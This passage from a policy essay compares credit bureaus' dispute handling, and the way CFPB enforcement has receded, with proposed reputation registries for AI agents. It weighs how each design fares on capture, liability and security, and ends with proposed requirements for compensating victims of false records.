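
### Customers, suppliers and everyone else

Lenders buy the credit bureaus' reports and supply most of the data in them, so a bureau that quarrelled with a large lender could lose a customer and a supplier at once. Borrowers are neither customers nor suppliers, and they can't opt out. Someone unhappy with Experian can't move their file to TransUnion, because the lender chooses which bureau to ask.

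Lenders want accurate reports, but they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid, so they press the bureaus harder about bad marks that are missing than about ones that are false.

Checking disputes carefully is also expensive. People disputed 38 million items with TransUnion in 2021, and spending an extra $3 on each would have cost $114 million. Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million over faulty code that produced wrong scores in 2022. The claimants' lawyers call this by far the largest class settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*). It took four years to reach and covers about 4 million people, or $25 each if they all claim. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the deal was still a proposal in October (KIRO 7, 2026, *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over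 credit score errors*). A bureau the size of TransUnion could save the $3 an item, pay for a settlement like this every year and still be $14 million better off.

The agent systems have different customers:

| System | Who pays | What the payer is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Owners and raters pay blockchain fees, and Quicknode sells other services | Little, because nobody pays for accuracy |
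| Experian's Agent Trust | Businesses that receive orders from agents | Fraud that got through, more than honest shoppers it blocked |
| AGTP-TRUST | The draft sets no fees, so issuers could charge customers or operators | Depends on who pays |
| ERC-8183 escrow | The customer, with a share for the evaluator in the sample code | Bad work that the evaluator approved |

Experian has not published a price for Agent Trust. When it added DataDome, a company that monitors agents' behaviour during a website visit, on 1 October 2026, the announcement included neither a price nor a launch customer, according to *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026). If shops pay, Agent Trust will have the same blind spot as credit reports, because shops rarely hear from shoppers whose agents were turned away.

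Charging operators instead would create a bias in their favor. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and before 2008 those agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. An AGTP issuer that depended on operators' fees would have the same incentive to be generous.

### What happened when enforcement receded

Borrowers can't leave the credit bureaus, so the bureaus have to be pressed by regulators and courts to treat borrowers well. In 2022 the CFPB criticised how the bureaus handled complaints. Over the next few years, according to ProPublica, the share of complaints that ended in relief, usually a change to the person's report, rose to about ten times its 2020 level.

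In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million. It found that Equifax had ignored documents people sent with their disputes and let deleted errors reappear on their reports, and it blamed the company's "excessive deference to furnishers". The order binds Equifax for five years and gave it about a year to make many of the required changes.

In February the CFPB's new acting director stopped nearly all of its work. Within five months the agency had dropped six lawsuits involving credit reporting rules, including one against TransUnion, according to the law firm Goodwin. The CFPB had also approved a separate case over TransUnion's disputes in July 2024, but that case never reached court. The agency continued its suit against Experian, which it accuses of failing to tell furnishers about disputes in more than 2 million cases. Experian denies the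 allegations.

ProPublica then compared how often each bureau resolved complaints in the consumer's favour:

| Bureau | Position with the CFPB in 2025 | Share of complaints that ended in relief |
|---|---|---|
| Experian | Defending a lawsuit over disputes | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | One lawsuit dropped, another never filed | Steady for several years, then roughly halved by October 2025 |
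| Equifax | Under a five-year order | No similar fall |

All three bureaus blame illegitimate complaints, many of them from credit-repair firms. Experian said it investigates every legitimate complaint but did not answer questions about the fall. TransUnion said it had changed how it handles complaints from third parties and now sends poorly documented ones to an internal channel, where nobody outside the company can see how many people get help.

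The CFPB reports that the three bureaus gave relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. It also found that companies had used different definitions of relief, and it has issued a manual to standardise them. The CFPB says the complaint data will not reliably show what consumers experience until companies follow the manual.

### What the relief rates can prove

The CFPB's totals and ProPublica's percentages can both be right. Relief rose by about 60% while complaints doubled, so a complaint became less likely to succeed. The total also doesn't show how much the companies differed. Experian gave relief in fewer than one complaint in a hundred, so nearly all of the 2.1 million cases of relief must have come from the other two bureaus.

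Comparing relief rates between bureaus is risky because their definitions are inconsistent. One company might count any change to a report as relief, while another counts only the change the person asked for. A bureau's own rate over time is better evidence, as long as its definition stays the same. Experian's files can't have become twenty times cleaner in a year, since most large furnishers send the same data to all three bureaus. Experian either treated complaints differently or labelled them differently, and the published figures don't show which.

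The timing and the contrast with Equifax suggest that enforcement matters. But the comparison covers only three companies, and the Equifax order doesn't mention complaints made through the CFPB. Experian's rate fell the furthest even though it was fighting the CFPB in court all year, so a lawsuit evidently wasn't enough pressure by itself. A binding order with deadlines may work better than the distant threat of a judgment, or Equifax may have kept its old policy.

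A high relief rate isn't always good either, because a bureau can delete accurate entries to avoid trouble, and a company under an order has more reason to do that. The fairest test would follow people who complained to all three bureaus about the same debt and check each bureau's answer against the lender's records. ProPublica found one such person, a Texan with a fraudulent account, who got relief from Equifax but not from the other two.

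Weaker enforcement probably explains part of the fall, though nobody can yet say how much, and finding out may get harder. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB removed more than a decade of guidance and public records from its website. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency said it would stop publishing people's descriptions of their complaints because they are one-sided. They are one-sided, but the agency could have fixed that by publishing the companies' answers beside them.

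The public shouldn't have to depend on one body to learn how an agent registry handles disputes. The registry could record the outcome of every dispute, using a fixed definition, on a public ledger from which neither it nor a later regulator could remove entries.

### Does the law cover an agent's record?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects only individuals, so it would probably not require anyone to investigate false information about the importer's agent. Small firms already have this problem with their own credit reports. CFPB (2022), a letter about one such case, warned that small firms may not benefit from the Act's protections, although they can lose loans, suppliers and customers because of errors.

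In its case against Dun & Bradstreet, the successor to Lewis Tappan's agency, the FTC said the company gave businesses no clear and reliable way to correct errors in their reports. It said the company also sold them CreditBuilder, a subscription that was supposed to help improve those reports but often didn't. A company that does both can make money from businesses' worry about its errors.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act's duties were written for consumers, so the FTC could not rely on them and instead accused Dun & Bradstreet of unfair and deceptive practices. Its 2022 order copies much of the Act. When a business reports an error, Dun & Bradstreet must delete the entry or reinvestigate it by a deadline, tell the business the result and show it the corrected information for free. It must also keep deleted errors from returning.

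The order binds only one company, and it came seven years after some of the businesses it offers refunds to first bought CreditBuilder, in April 2015. It doesn't compensate anyone for a lost contract, and the CFPB doubted in its letter that refunds alone would deter future failures. In 2025 Dun & Bradstreet agreed to pay $5.7 million after the FTC accused it of breaking the order. The new allegations were more about sales than accuracy, and included claims that staff told customers paid products would raise their scores. The company must now have an outside firm check its sales calls, and its leaders must certify each year that it is complying.

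A business can also sue for defamation. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award to a Vermont builder after Dun & Bradstreet wrongly told five subscribers that the builder was bankrupt. But few operators could afford a lawsuit over an agent that earns $100 a month.

The Act may still cover some agents, because a file on an agent can also be a file on a person. The Act defines a consumer report as information bearing on a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation, among other things, that a company supplies to help others decide whether that person gets credit, insurance, a job or certain other benefits. Coverage therefore depends on whether the company can link the agent to a person and whether the decision is about that person.

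| Agent | Who the file describes | Would the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The importer's agent | A company | Probably not |
| A consumer's shopping agent in Agent Trust | A verified person, through their device and agent | Perhaps, if a shop refuses that person because of the score |
| A translation agent that one person runs from home | In effect, that person's work and income | Probably, if a scoring company sells the file to a lender deciding on a personal loan |
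| The same agent under a certified pseudonym | Nobody, unless the issuer reveals the name | Probably not, until someone makes the link |

Experian says Agent Trust creates "a continuous, auditable history" that connects who the user is with how the agent behaves. That sounds a lot like a file on the user. Experian could answer that it sells a fraud check and doesn't judge whether anyone deserves credit, and a court may have to decide. Users have a stronger position in Europe, because data protection law there covers any information about an identifiable person, and the rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria would probably help them.

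The CFPB might never inspect a registry, even if the Act covered it. The agency routinely supervises only companies with more than $7 million a year in receipts from consumer reporting, and in August 2025 it proposed raising the limit to $41 million. According to Goodwin, the CFPB estimated that at least six companies would remain above the new limit. Most new agent registries would be too small for routine supervision. The CFPB also withdrew a proposal to treat companies that sell sensitive consumer data as credit bureaus, so the range of companies the Act covers can change with each administration.

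A registry doesn't need to determine whether an operator is a person or a company if it gives every operator the same rights to see, dispute and correct a record. The Dun & Bradstreet order suggests that this is practical for businesses.

### Four ways to keep the records

| | Commercial bureau | Public ledger | Credentials the agent carries | Competing scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture: who could bend it? | Its paying customers | Whoever posts the most ratings or can change the software | Friendly issuers, and operators who hide bad results | Operators who shop for a lenient scorer |
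| Exit: who can leave? | Customers, but not the agents it scores | Anyone can copy the data, but nobody can delete it | The operator | Customers, and operators only if customers accept another scorer |
| Liability: who can a victim sue? | A company with money | Often nobody | The issuer, if traceable | The scorer that made the mistake, if the victim can tell which |
| Security: what can a thief take? | Every file at once | Little that is secret | One agent's key, or an issuer's | One scorer's files or key |

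**A commercial bureau** is the easiest operator to sue, but it is also the hardest to leave. theCUBE Research says whoever runs Experian's registry "holds a switch", because network companies can block an agent before its request reaches the shop.

A bureau also puts a lot of data in one place. In 2017 hackers stole sensitive information about nearly 150 million people from Equifax through a known flaw in web software that the company had failed to fix. Equifax later agreed to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. But most of the victims had never chosen to give it their data, and a Social Security number is hard to replace.

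Splitting the data among ten companies might not reduce the number of files stolen. If each company held 15 million files and had the same yearly chance of a break-in as one bureau holding all 150 million, hackers would steal the same number on average, though the largest single theft would be a tenth as large. If the ten companies had weaker security, the average would rise. Storing less data lowers both the average and the largest theft, so a registry should delete links between people and purchases as soon as it no longer needs them.

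Agent registries have one advantage over credit bureaus after a breach, since an operator can replace a stolen key within minutes. But a thief who could change records would do more damage than one who only copied them, because raising the scores of a thousand hijacked agents would give them access to every shop that trusted the registry.

**A public ledger** prevents any company from quietly deleting entries and keeps the data available if a scorer disappears. It also holds little secret data to steal. The drawback is that a private person's history stays public for good, and a victim of false ratings may be able to trace them only to an anonymous wallet. Somebody also still has some control over the ledger, because somebody writes the registry's programs, and customers should ask who can change them.

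theCUBE Research prefers **credentials the agent carries**. Each customer or tester signs a statement about the agent, the agent presents it, and the next customer checks the signature without asking a central registry. No company holds the file, charges for each lookup or can switch the agent off. The writer's company sells certification and an audit log for such systems.

The weakness is that the agent decides what to show. If the translation agent has done 100 jobs and 70 went well, its operator could present the 70 favorable statements and discard the rest. Borrowers would do the same if they received each lender's report and could choose which to pass on. theCUBE Research would have the registry keep proof that each statement exists but not its contents, which could help. If the registry numbers the statements, the importer can see that the agent received 100 and showed only 70, and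 treat the missing 30 as failures, so the operator would gain nothing by hiding them.

Credentials that an agent carries are much better for proving identity and authority than for showing conduct, because an operator has no reason to hide proof of who it is but may withhold records of bad behavior. Loosemore warns that some agents will act through a customer's own browser and arrive with no evidence, so a service also needs its own limits.

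**Competing scorers** let customers leave a bad service. This would help operators only if customers cared how often a scorer wrongly blocks honest agents, which is a good reason to publish those rates. Three credit bureaus already compete in the United States, but they compete for lenders. Rebecca Sheppard was not choosing among them when all three told her that her ex-husband's loan was hers.

Hood concedes that a protocol cannot stop a compromised issuer from giving any agent any score, and suggests that customers accept scores from several independent issuers. This offers some protection, depending on how customers combine the scores. Suppose two honest issuers give a bad agent 0.42 and 0.48, and hackers who control a third give it 0.99. The average is 0.63, enough to pass a threshold of 0.60, but the middle score is 0.48. The hackers would need to control a second issuer to raise the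 middle score above the threshold. Using the middle score doesn't help if all three issuers rely on the same false entries.

None of the four does well on every test, but a registry can combine them. The agent carries proof of its identity and authority. A ledger holds numbered fingerprints of job records, and the parties keep the records themselves. Several companies compute scores from whatever the operator releases, and customers hold anything it withholds against the agent. This would cost more than having one company do everything, so it makes most sense for jobs where a customer has a lot to lose.

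### Who pays for a wrong record?

theCUBE Research proposes that no company should both supply the evidence about an agent and issue the verdict on it. Experian, by contrast, issues the token, keeps the registry and calculates the score. If it made a mistake, it would also be the first to judge whether it had, and admitting one might expose it to a claim. The essay adds that recourse takes three parties: one to keep the record, a neutral one to rule on disputes and one with enough money to pay.

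Dividing the work lets each party blame another. Credit reporting already splits it between furnishers and bureaus, and the CFPB found Equifax too willing to accept whatever the furnisher said. An operator whose score collapses can't easily tell whether a rater lied, the record-keeper altered an entry or the scorer's code failed. One company should therefore pay the operator first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, as a shop does when it refunds a faulty kettle and then bills the manufacturer. The record-keeper is the natural choice because every entry passes through it. On a public ledger with no owner, a marketplace that relies on the ledger could do this instead.

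Compensating agents for false marks could have a modest cost. The agent that earns $100 a month would lose $530 if a false mark drove its customers away for six months. If this happened to one agent in 1,000 every month, compensation would cost 53 cents per agent per month. But a software fault like Equifax's could affect every agent at once. If 10,000 such agents lost all their income for three weeks, the company would owe about $700,000, so it would need insurance or reserves.

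If the registry were liable only for false bad marks, it would have an incentive to delete anything an operator complained about. Customers who lose money because of false good marks should be able to sue too, but only if the record was false because the registry broke its own rules. An importer who hires a translation agent, for example, shouldn't be able to sue the registry over every bad translation. US law made a similar trade-off for credit bureaus. The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposed duties on them but also protected them from most defamation suits by consumers.

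Two requirements follow:

1. Separate companies keep the records, calculate the scores and rule on disputes, and an agent can take its complete record elsewhere. To test this, have an outsider trace who owns and pays each company. Then let testers take control of one of at least three scorers and give a bad trial agent a perfect score, while a second trial agent moves to another registry and tries to leave its failures behind. The system passes if no company controls or mainly funds another, if customers still refuse the bad agent, and if the second agent's failures either arrive with it or show up as missing.
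2. One named company compensates anyone harmed by a false record, whether the victim is a person or a business, and can afford to. To test this, publish false low scores for 20 trial agents, half of them run by individuals and half by companies, and false high scores for 20 others that then fail their customers. The system passes if every victim can identify the company, if it pays their measured losses within 30 days of a ruling without a lawsuit, and if its insurance or reserves would cover three weeks of wrong scores for every agent it lists.
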